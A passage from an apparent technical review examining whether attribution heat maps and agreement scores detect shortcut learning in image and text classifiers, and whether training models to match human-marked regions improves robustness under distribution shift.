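The 3% figure makes the methods look slightly worse than they are because it pools test images with and without the watermark, so the watermark itself causes most of the variation. The published means and standard errors imply that, on watermarked images alone, confounded versus balanced training explains roughly 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and nearly 20% for LRP-αβ. A difference of that size is easy to detect when averaged over a whole test set. But a developer rarely has a version of the same network trained on balanced data for comparison,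 and the ranking fails anyway once the networks trained without watermarks are included.

### Edges and brightness

If salience drives attribution, a method with no trained model should produce similar maps. Clark and colleagues tried a Laplace filter, which responds to sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Its ratio was about 1.69 on watermarked images and 1.06 on the others. Integrated gradients on the balanced networks gave almost the same ratios, 1.68 and 1.04.

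They then inverted the image encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The images contained the same information, and newly trained networks performed as before, with the confounded ones dropping from 92.2% to 78.2% on balanced images. But the attributions changed a lot. Adding a watermark now *lowered* the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and also for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks.

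For integrated gradients, much of this happens because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. Zero originally meant black, so a pale watermark was far from the baseline and got a large multiplier. After the change, zero meant white, so the watermark was close to the baseline. An arbitrary choice of pixel encoding can therefore change an agreement score as much as a real shortcut does. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still put more attribution on watermarked areas after the change, which suggests they respond more to edges than to brightness.

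A second experiment used lightness, a cue with no location. Networks classified images as animals or vehicles, and the confounded data had half the animals darkened and half the vehicles brightened. AUROC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer correlated with class, a larger drop than in the watermark experiment. For four of the five methods, the share of attribution on the lightness values depended mainly on the test image's brightness, regardless of training. With deconvolution, that share rose for darkened and brightened images only in networks trained on the confounded data, as it should for a shortcut detector. But deconvolution failed on watermarks, so this success is hard to rely on.

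### What happens to the horse watermark

The field's founding success was the discovery of a horse classifier that used a source tag. Clark and colleagues ran LRP-αβ with the same parameters as that study and got strong attribution on watermarks even for networks trained on images without watermarks. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the tag.

Cut-and-paste edits proved that the horse classifier did use its tag, though, and the new experiment doesn't affect that evidence. An agreement score doesn't include such a check. Salience also doesn't easily explain why the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, but the two classifiers were of very different types, so their maps might have differed for other reasons.

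Clark and colleagues tested one small network design with default settings for each attribution method. The methods might do better on larger networks or with tuned settings. However, tuning usually requires knowing where the attribution should fall, and a developer looking for unknown shortcuts doesn't know that.

### Maps of models that ignore the cue

Earlier planted-cue experiments had looked more encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network then classified empty sky and bamboo scenes with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the attribution to the background, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for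 unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the researchers concluded that attribution can identify a background shortcut.

Those scores all come from a network that relied on the background, so they show that the methods can respond to a shortcut. To calculate the false-alarm rate, we also need maps from a network that ignores the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task they planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in one class.

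They confirmed reliance with a behavioural test that uses no attribution. They added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. A model counted as "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and as "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. The table gives the SSIM between the model's heat map on tagged images and an ideal map with all attribution on the tag.

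| Task and method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For X-rays, the similarity is between 0.06 and 0.21 higher when the model relies on the tag. For dog photographs, reliance makes almost no difference, and gradient maps match the tag slightly better when the model ignores it. A model that ignores the tag in one task can also score higher than a model that relies on it in another, so a developer could not use a fixed cut-off. These results fit Clark and colleagues' finding well, even though the teams used different images, cues and measures.

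Results were worse for models that relied on a blurred background, with similarity between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. A blur removes edges, whereas a tag adds them, so salience would predict this failure too.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues found another sign that heat maps depend heavily on the image. They computed gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. The maps looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, although the rank correlation between their pixels was practically zero (0.001). Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that one network had not been trained on clothing.

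### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues distinguish known cues, which an engineer already suspects, from unknown ones. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can collect tagged X-rays, check where the attribution falls, and then remove the tags to see whether the model's answers change. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at untagged X-rays, where there is no tag for a heat map to highlight.

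They simulated the unknown case by comparing the attribution maps of spurious and normal models on images without the cue. If the maps are nearly the same, the user gets no warning. On the bone-age task with the planted tag, the SSIM between the maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth, guided backpropagation. They concluded that none of the methods could conclusively reveal an unknown cue.

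That conclusion seems right for a user with a single model, but these numbers don't strongly support it. By the team's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But two normal models might differ just as much, and a user who doesn't know what a normal map looks like can't interpret the difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues.

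Agreement scores avoid part of this problem, because attribution on a tag would lower the score even if nobody suspected the tag. This works only if the test images contain the tag, which they probably will if they come from the same hospital as the training data. The tag must also receive clearly more attribution when the model uses it than when the model ignores it, and the results above make that doubtful.

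Another approach is to identify cues that were not known in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and lists surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task, writing each as a true-or-false rule that a program can run on any text. A second language model later edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on a pattern. This method needs no attribution, but it can find only shortcuts that the first model lists.

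### Can people spot the shortcut?

Both Adebayo studies also tested human users. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were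 wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut does not make such visible errors while the test data still contain the shortcut.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Both groups gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model.

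The only clear rejection, a median of 2, came from people who were warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a concept affects the model's output. The user defines the concept by supplying example images, so the method can test for a tag only if someone thinks of tags. Unwarned TCAV users also gave a median of 3.

These results look less favourable than those of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose non-expert participants used LIME to pick the better of two text classifiers. This may be partly because their participants compared two models side by side. Judging one model alone requires some idea of what a good heat map looks like, and an agreement score is similarly hard to interpret without a reference value.

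### Planted words

For text, the results depend much more on the method. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word gives the label.
- A word gives the label only if a second word is also present.
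- Two words give the label by their order.

They sampled existing texts, inserted the words, set the label to match and added the modified texts to the training data, which grew by 20%. To check that the models used the shortcut, they tested them on texts where only the planted words predicted the label. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer looking at ordinary test accuracy would hardly notice the change.

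The main measure was precision. For a two-word shortcut, this is the fraction of the two highest-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT (a pretrained transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence). The ranges below cover all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
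| Gradient, mean of its components | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but reduce them to one value per word in different ways. Both networks represent each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. Scoring words by the length of this gradient vector identifies the planted words in BERT almost perfectly. Scoring them by the mean of its components mostly fails because positive and negative values cancel. An agreement score based on the mean would therefore miss a shortcut that a score based on the length would catch.

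For BERT, integrated gradients did better with a "mask" token as the baseline instead of zeros, ranging from 0.47 to 0.99, but remained well behind the plain gradient. A method could also succeed on an easy shortcut and fail on a slightly harder one. In the LSTM, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for every single-word shortcut but only 0.35 for the word-in-context shortcut in long film reviews.

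This is the best evidence that attribution can find a shortcut in a transformer. But all the scored models use the planted words, so precision measures hits and not false alarms. The experiment does not show whether an odd new word would also rank high in a BERT model that ignores it, as the watermark did in Clark and colleagues' networks. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Varying the strength of the shortcut

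Most of these experiments compare a model that relies heavily on a cue with one that hardly uses it. Developers usually choose between models that differ less, so experiments that vary the cue's strength in steps are more useful.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeatedly trains the same small convolutional network on small photographs of dogs, ships and cars, adding a patch to a larger fraction of the dog images each time. As the fraction rises, accuracy falls on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, and the share of the strongest attribution that lies inside the patch rises. Attribution here follows the network's reliance on the cue, at least for this method and a single compact patch.

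Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, vary natural features instead of adding artificial ones. For example, they change how often hair colour goes with gender in celebrity photographs, or how often a diagnosis goes with sex in medical scans. They train one model on skewed data, one on balanced data and one to predict the sensitive attribute, such as sex. They then rank image regions by attribution for each model. If the skewed model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the skewed model has probably learned the shortcut. They report that their measures respond to the strength of the association in the training data.

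The balanced model helps because a bright edge is likely to affect all three models' maps, so differences between the maps are more informative about training. This design also handles cues that people cannot see, such as signs of sex in a brain scan. However, it needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced model, and a developer with both could simply measure accuracy in each group.

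There is less evidence on vision transformers. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV, the method that helped warned users reject a shortcut model. They hid each concept in test images and measured the change in the model's output. For a vision transformer, the rank correlation between TCAV's scores and these changes was 0.21 on celebrity faces and 0.09 on everyday scenes. Their own method's scores matched the changes better, partly because that method also hides concepts and measures the change.

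### From planted cues to natural ones

Unlike natural data, planted cues give researchers a known answer to test methods against. Experiments with these cues show that some methods respond to a shortcut and that several respond almost as strongly to a cue the model ignores. They cannot show how often either happens with shortcuts that models learn on their own.

Planted cues are typically compact, conspicuous and separate from the object, and they often predict the label almost perfectly. Natural shortcuts can be weaker, spread over the whole image or mixed with the relevant features, as texture is with shape. Good results with a tag therefore may not carry over to scanner contrast, and the results for blur and lightness suggest that they often won't. Bad results may not fully carry over either. A watermark stands out more than the animal beneath it, but grass behind a cow may stand out less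 than the cow. Salience could then push attribution toward the cow even if the model relies on the grass, and the model would get a high agreement score but fail on images of cows on a beach.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for natural cues in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, 196 in this case, and can run with one of them missing. Kang and colleagues removed each patch in turn and recorded the drop in confidence, which avoids the artefacts caused by covering a patch with a grey square. They divided the largest drop outside the bounding box around the object by the largest drop inside it. Some images with high ratios contained a watermark that the model seemed to use. Others showed ping-pong balls, pucks or space bars, which are so small that the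 surroundings may be a sensible guide, or had boxes that covered only part of the object.

Most of the ratio's apparent difference between easy and hard images comes from small objects. For a standard vision transformer, the ratio averaged 0.64 on images that all three tested models classified correctly and 0.94 on images that at least one got wrong. But with larger objects, the images with errors had lower ratios, meaning better agreement. They averaged 0.57 against 0.62 when the box covered 81 to 120 patches, and 0.39 against 0.51 for larger boxes.

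## Training image classifiers to use the marked region

If agreement and robustness are correlated, training that raises one should usually raise the other. Researchers can test this by training classifiers with explanation regularisation, then measuring agreement and accuracy on shifted data.

### Penalising gradients outside the mask

Most of this work builds on a loss function that Ross and colleagues published alongside Decoy MNIST. For one training input it is

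L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The last term keeps the network's weights θⱼ small. In the middle term, Aᵢ is 1 if a person has marked input value i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term therefore pushes the gradient toward zero on irrelevant pixels and does not constrain it elsewhere. Ross and colleagues chose this over enlarging the relevant gradients because a confident classifier should have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be.

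One experiment showed the effect on images of 5 × 5 pixels. Either of two rules was enough to determine the class: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. The network consistently learned the corner rule, but penalising gradients on the corners made it switch to the other. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or only 50 if every training batch included annotated ones.

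The weight λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by validation accuracy, but if the validation data contain the same shortcut, a model that stops using it will have lower accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal.

When there are only two classes, a network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident. Let p be the probability of one class and z = log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient inside the penalty is then (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x. At p = 0.9, its magnitude is 0.8 times that of the gradient of z, but at p = 0.5 it is zero, however heavily the model relies on the background. This may be one reason why later teams struggled to get good results from the penalty.

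Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalised the difference between the two class scores instead:

L = classification loss + λ‖(1 − M) × ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x‖₂

M is 1 on the lesion and 0 elsewhere, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the scores for "ill" and "healthy". If these are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, their difference is z, so this penalty does not vanish at p = 0.5.

With 64 or 128 training images, GradMask raised test AUROC from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans. AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. That fall is the clearest of the four effects, judging by the published spread over 20 seeds. The experiment tested whether masks reduce overfitting on small datasets. It did not measure agreement or introduce a known shift.

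### Matching activations

Viviano and colleagues added a method called ActDiff, short for activation difference. It runs each training image through the network twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The loss is

L = classification loss + λ‖o(x_shuffled) − o(x)‖₂

where o is the output of a late layer. If the two outputs match, the background has no effect on the features the classifier uses for its decision. ActDiff never computes an attribution. This makes it a useful comparison with GradMask, because any rise in agreement would be a by-product of training and not its target.

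They also tested two simpler variants. The "adversarial" version trains a second network to detect from the classifier's internal features whether the background was shuffled, and trains the classifier to make this impossible. The "masked" version trains the classifier on images with shuffled backgrounds.

The team used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for all the classifiers and trained each final version with ten random seeds. They measured IoU with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

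### Counting crosses

The first test used 500 synthetic training images, each with one or two crosses in any position. Images with one cross always had a small box in one bottom corner, and images with two crosses always had it in the other. The validation and test images swapped the corners. A classifier that relied on the box would therefore rank every test image wrongly and have an AUROC of 0, while one that counted crosses could reach 1.

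Ordinary training produced an AUROC of 0. Models trained with ActDiff or the adversarial method learned to count, though the adversarial method was slow to converge. GradMask and the Ross penalty prevented reliance on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best performance. Across all seeds, IoU and AUROC were strongly positively correlated.

The networks trained on shuffled backgrounds were an exception. They could count crosses but still had attribution on the box, even though they had never seen an intact box in training and so could not have learned that it predicted the label. Clark and colleagues later found the same pattern with watermarks.

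### Two chest X-ray tasks

The next two tests used real X-rays with a shortcut created by sampling. In the first, classifiers had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 10% from NIH. In validation and testing, these proportions were reversed. There were equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and equal numbers from each collection, so a classifier could use the source of an image to predict illness in training. In the second test, classifiers had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The skew was again 90% in training and reversed in validation and testing.

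The table gives test results averaged over ten seeds.

| Training method | Heart, AUROC | Heart, IoU (integrated gradients) | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, IoU (integrated gradients) | Pneumonia, IoU (input gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
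| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Agreement and AUROC diverged most clearly in the pneumonia results. ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20, far below chance, to 0.68, while its integrated-gradients IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best input-gradient IoU, so anyone selecting by that score would have chosen it over ActDiff, even though its AUROC was 0.49, about chance.

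The heart task looks more favorable to agreement scores because GradMask and ActDiff improved both AUROC and IoU. But shuffling backgrounds gave the highest AUROC while slightly lowering input-gradient IoU, from 0.40 to 0.38. Across the six methods, mean AUROC and mean IoU correlate at 0.19 to 0.49 for the heart task and −0.70 to −0.12 for pneumonia, depending on the attribution method. With only six points, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. Viviano and colleagues also plotted every seed separately and found no relationship on either X-ray task like the one for crosses.

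GradMask gives some support to the training form of the claim. It raised both AUROC and input-gradient IoU in both tasks, compared with ordinary training on the skewed data. The Ross penalty hardly tests the claim, because the hyperparameter search selected λ = 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, in both tasks.

The team also trained classifiers on X-rays without the skew. On the heart task, GradMask raised input-gradient IoU from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUROC only rose from 0.93 to 0.94. On pneumonia, an ordinary classifier trained and tested without the skew had an input-gradient IoU of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.76. GradMask had the same IoU on the skewed version, but its AUROC was 0.49. The test sets differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a developer could infer little about a model's performance from an IoU of 0.17.

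The single-input form of the claim was no better supported. Viviano and colleagues averaged the heat maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The averages clearly differed for the crosses but showed no obvious pattern for the X-rays.

### Did the masks cause the gains?

A follow-up search that allowed much smaller weights for the ActDiff penalty selected a λ of about 10⁻¹² on the skewed pneumonia data. AUROC was 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.68 with λ = 1.6. Viviano and colleagues suspect that ActDiff has a strong effect even at tiny weights when the masks are small. This seems unlikely, because at 10⁻¹² the penalty contributes almost nothing to the network's updates. Much of the gain could instead come from the learning rate, which sets the size of those updates and was nearly 600 times lower than for the ordinary classifier, or from some side effect of running shuffled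 images through the network. The study's largest improvement on real images may therefore have had little to do with the penalty. The models still show that AUROC can be much higher with no rise in IoU, but they are poor evidence that matching activations made them robust.

The validation set also had the reversed correlation, so the team could choose settings that worked under the shift, which developers often can't do. In a check with five seeds, the team gave the validation set the same skew as the training set and fixed λ at 1. On the heart task, GradMask still improved test AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74, and shuffled backgrounds reached 0.78. On pneumonia, GradMask stayed at the ordinary classifier's 0.37 and ActDiff fell to 0.33. The ordinary pneumonia classifier had a validation AUROC of 0.92, so validation would not have revealed its poor test performance.

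Viviano and colleagues note that they used small samples and large shifts, that all their real data were medical, and that they did not test methods that control attribution without masks. They also point out that a confounder may lie inside the mask, which is plausible for pneumonia because the direction of the beam changes how the lungs themselves look. The IoU values for pneumonia are also very low. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, chance alone gives an IoU of about 0.05, so a change from 0.05 to 0.02 is weak evidence of which features the network learned.

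### Birds, camera traps and swapped backgrounds

Photographs with clearly outlined objects should be easier for agreement scores. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) trained variants of ResNet-50, a larger standard network, on three datasets of such photographs. They penalised the squared gradient of the correct class's score outside the mask, after finding that the original Ross formula performed poorly.

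They compared this penalty with two ways of editing the training images. A *counterfactual* image has the object removed and the hole filled in, and they trained the network not to give it the original label. A *factual* image keeps the object and the label but has a new background, such as random noise or shuffled pixels.

Their agreement score measures how well ranking pixels by attribution separates the object from the background. It is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is 100% if every object pixel ranks above every background pixel. They computed attributions with DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP values.

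In the waterbird data, 95% of training birds appeared on their usual background. The table gives results for test birds on the usual background and on the opposite one.

| Training method | AUPR, opposite background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, opposite background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 55.0% | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1,000 | 57.7% | 97.6% | 72.4% |
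| Factual images, noise background | 50.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Counterfactual images, realistic filling | 48.4% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both kinds of image and the penalty | 50.2% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The strong penalty produced the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy on opposite backgrounds. Counterfactual images raised that accuracy by 9.5 points without raising agreement. Across all the waterbird models the team trained, agreement and accuracy on opposite backgrounds had a weak positive correlation of about 0.28 (R² = 0.08).

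The second dataset came from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and the classifiers had to recognise animals at new locations. R² was 0.16 on this dataset. The gradient penalty raised AUROC from 70.2% to 72.2% at new locations, and from 82.1% to 86.6% at locations seen in training. The larger gain at familiar locations suggests that the penalty improved learning in general more than it protected against the shift.

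Agreement was most predictive on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. When the test images had backgrounds from a different class, R² was 0.4, a correlation of about 0.63. With the original backgrounds, there was no positive relationship. The 0.4 may partly reflect general model quality, since training with shuffled backgrounds improved accuracy on both the original and altered photographs. Chang and colleagues did not check whether agreement added any predictive information beyond ordinary accuracy.

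They also tested the models' behaviour on the same images by replacing each background with one from the next class and recording how much the probability of that class rose. The rise was 10.1 percentage points for ordinary models, 9.2 for models trained with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 for models trained with counterfactual images. The shuffled-background models had higher agreement than the counterfactual models (61.6% against 58.7%) even though they relied more on the background.

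### Penalties compared with perturbations

Changing the irrelevant pixels during training is a direct alternative to penalising their gradients. Heo and colleagues compared the two approaches, using this loss for the perturbation side:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

Here ℓ is the classification loss, m is 1 on irrelevant inputs, and the maximum is over all changes ε in which no entry exceeds a set size. The model must classify correctly even under the worst permitted change to the irrelevant inputs. Finding that change exactly is usually too hard, so they tried three approximations. The first averages over random noise, and the second follows gradients to search for a damaging change. The third calculates guaranteed limits on the output over all permitted changes, but it works only for small networks.

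The main advantage is that training covers a whole region around each input, whereas a gradient penalty controls only the slope at the input itself. Heo and colleagues proved that the effect of the irrelevant input is then limited by how far any point lies from the region where training succeeded. The proof uses the same Gaussian-process model as their analysis of gradient penalties. Thorough training can shrink this limit without making the whole function smoother. In their two-dimensional example, the guaranteed version produced an almost straight boundary without penalising large weights.

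Perturbations work less well when there are many irrelevant inputs, because damaging changes are harder to find. Combining them with a gradient penalty gave the best results, cutting the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method on one synthetic and three real datasets. The large gain from adding perturbations suggests that a small gradient at the training inputs is not enough to remove a shortcut.

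The results of Chang and colleagues are more mixed and depend on how the backgrounds were altered. Random backgrounds beat the gradient penalty on waterbirds, and shuffled backgrounds beat it on ImageNet-9. But backgrounds altered by a gradient-based attack lowered accuracy on waterbirds to 69.3%, below ordinary training, and no background edit beat the penalty on new camera locations.

### The gains from ALIGN

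Two recent methods that guide attribution during training, ALIGN and EGAT, reportedly improve accuracy under distribution shift. Both were tested on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with five shared classes. Models were trained on one collection at a time and tested on the other three, which gives 12 transfers.

ALIGN, by Hong and colleagues, trains a mask generator to find regions that keep the classifier confident when the rest of the image is hidden, and that reduce its confidence when they are hidden. Extra terms favour small, smooth masks. ALIGN then trains the classifier to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, alternating between training the two networks.

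ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 VLCS transfers. Its average accuracy over all 12 was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs from four locations, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12 transfers, though it had the best AUROC in 6. Its average accuracy there was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 34.5% for SGDrop, the most accurate method on average. SGDrop hides the regions with the *highest* attribution during training, so that the network learns to use more of the image.

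These results are weak evidence about agreement with people, because Hong and colleagues never compared the classifier's attributions with human masks. A generator trained on the classifier's own confidence could learn to mark the background when it helps classification.

Their check on the generator is also hard to interpret. They replaced its masks with each pixel's brightness, which carries no information about where the object is. On test photographs from VOC2007, one of the four collections, accuracy was 86.90% with brightness and 86.91% with ALIGN's masks. On the other three, brightness scored 0.1 to 2.4 points lower than ALIGN. The figures for ALIGN without guidance are identical to those for a rival method, DRE, on every measure, so they may not come from a separate run. The check also used only data from the same source as the training set, which leaves open whether the guidance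 caused any of the gain under shift.

### The gains from EGAT

EGAT, by Chen and colleagues, combines adversarial training, a loss term that keeps Grad-CAM maps stable under attack, another that matches the maps to a greyscale copy of the image, and training on blends of two images of the same class. Any of these could improve accuracy under shift.

Over the 12 VLCS transfers, EGAT averaged 65.9% accuracy, against 61.5% for ordinary training. It ranked first in 4 transfers and never below third. However, the results for two rival methods, DRE and SGDrop, look wrong. For each method, three pairs of opposite transfers (such as Caltech101 to SUN09 and SUN09 to Caltech101) have the same accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the gain over ordinary training.

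IGR, a competing method without this problem, penalises input gradients over the whole image. It averaged 63.6%, so it achieved nearly half of EGAT's gain without using a mask.

Chen and colleagues also tested training without the greyscale term, but only on data from the training source, not under distribution shift. Accuracy on images altered by an attack hardly changed on most datasets, so the robustness to attack must come mainly from the adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 4.7 points on one dataset and by less on the others, except for one where it rose slightly.

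The best evidence for masks in either paper comes from replacing EGAT's greyscale guide with human-labelled guides. For networks trained on Caltech101, the human-labelled guides raised accuracy from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy on all three. Marking the right region therefore seems to help, but Chen and colleagues report no agreement scores for these networks. Switching from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad with the greyscale guide also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.5 points, so at least some of the benefit depends on how well the training signal works, regardless of which region is marked.

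### Why a training gain does not validate the score

Even if a penalty raises both agreement and OOD accuracy, a developer choosing among finished models cannot assume that the one with the highest agreement is the most robust. In an invented example, three ordinary classifiers have agreement scores of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and OOD accuracies of 74%, 70% and 72%. Three penalised versions each score 0.20 higher on agreement and 5 points higher on accuracy. The correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.67 across all six models, which looks like good support for the score, but −0.5 within each group of three. A developer who picked the penalised model with the highest agreement would get 77% accuracy, when 79% was available.

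Training a model to improve its agreement score can also make the score less informative. A small background gradient may be a sign that a network trained without a penalty learned the object, but after training with one, it may only show that the penalty worked at the training inputs. This happened in Heo and colleagues' network, whose decision boundary curved between those inputs. The waterbird models with λ = 1,000 had the highest agreement for a similar reason, and this did not make them robust.

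The accuracy gain may also be a side effect of smoothing the model. Ross and colleagues note that if a person marks every input value as irrelevant, their formula penalises all gradients, which can improve generalisation by itself. Heo and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect with ordinary masks. The penalty tends to smooth the whole model because shrinking every gradient also shrinks the irrelevant ones.

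Keeping the penalty but changing the masks can separate these explanations. If random masks of the same size improve OOD accuracy just as much, the gain cannot come from showing the network the right region. ALIGN's brightness masks and EGAT's noisy guides are partial versions of this control. Researchers have tested random annotations more directly in visual question answering.

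## Text classifiers: training on rationales and ranking models by attribution

Researchers have trained text classifiers to raise their agreement score under one attribution method, then checked them with other methods. These experiments can show whether this training also makes a model rely more on the marked features.

For text, explanation regularisation usually takes the form

L = L_class + λ × L_expl

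where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, L_expl measures the gap between the model's attribution and the human rationale, and λ sets the weight of that gap. Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this one usually also pulls attribution up on the marked words.

Suppose a positive review reads "a truly superb film" and someone has marked "truly superb". If attributions add up to 1, the target for the four words is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A model with attributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a mean absolute error of 0.35. If training moves them to 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the error falls to 0.05. This training is meant to make the model base its answer on "truly superb", and on similar words in reviews of restaurants or blenders.

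### Changing attention without changing reliance

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this hope on sentiment classification. They trained the transformer BigBird-RoBERTa-base on 6,920 examples from SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and used a published heuristic to select the relevant words in each sentence. The shifted test sets were two collections of longer film reviews (Movies and IMDB), Yelp reviews of businesses, and Amazon reviews of films and television. They trained each kind of model with 15 random seeds.

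Each layer of a transformer updates the vector for every word by mixing in the vectors of other words, in proportions called attention weights. This model computes its answer from the vector at one special position, so the last layer's attention weights from that position are a popular attribution that takes little compute. They are a *local* attribution because they describe a single layer. But by the last layer, the vector at "superb" may also hold information from every other word in the review, so the model can put all its last-layer attention on "superb" and still use the rest of the text.

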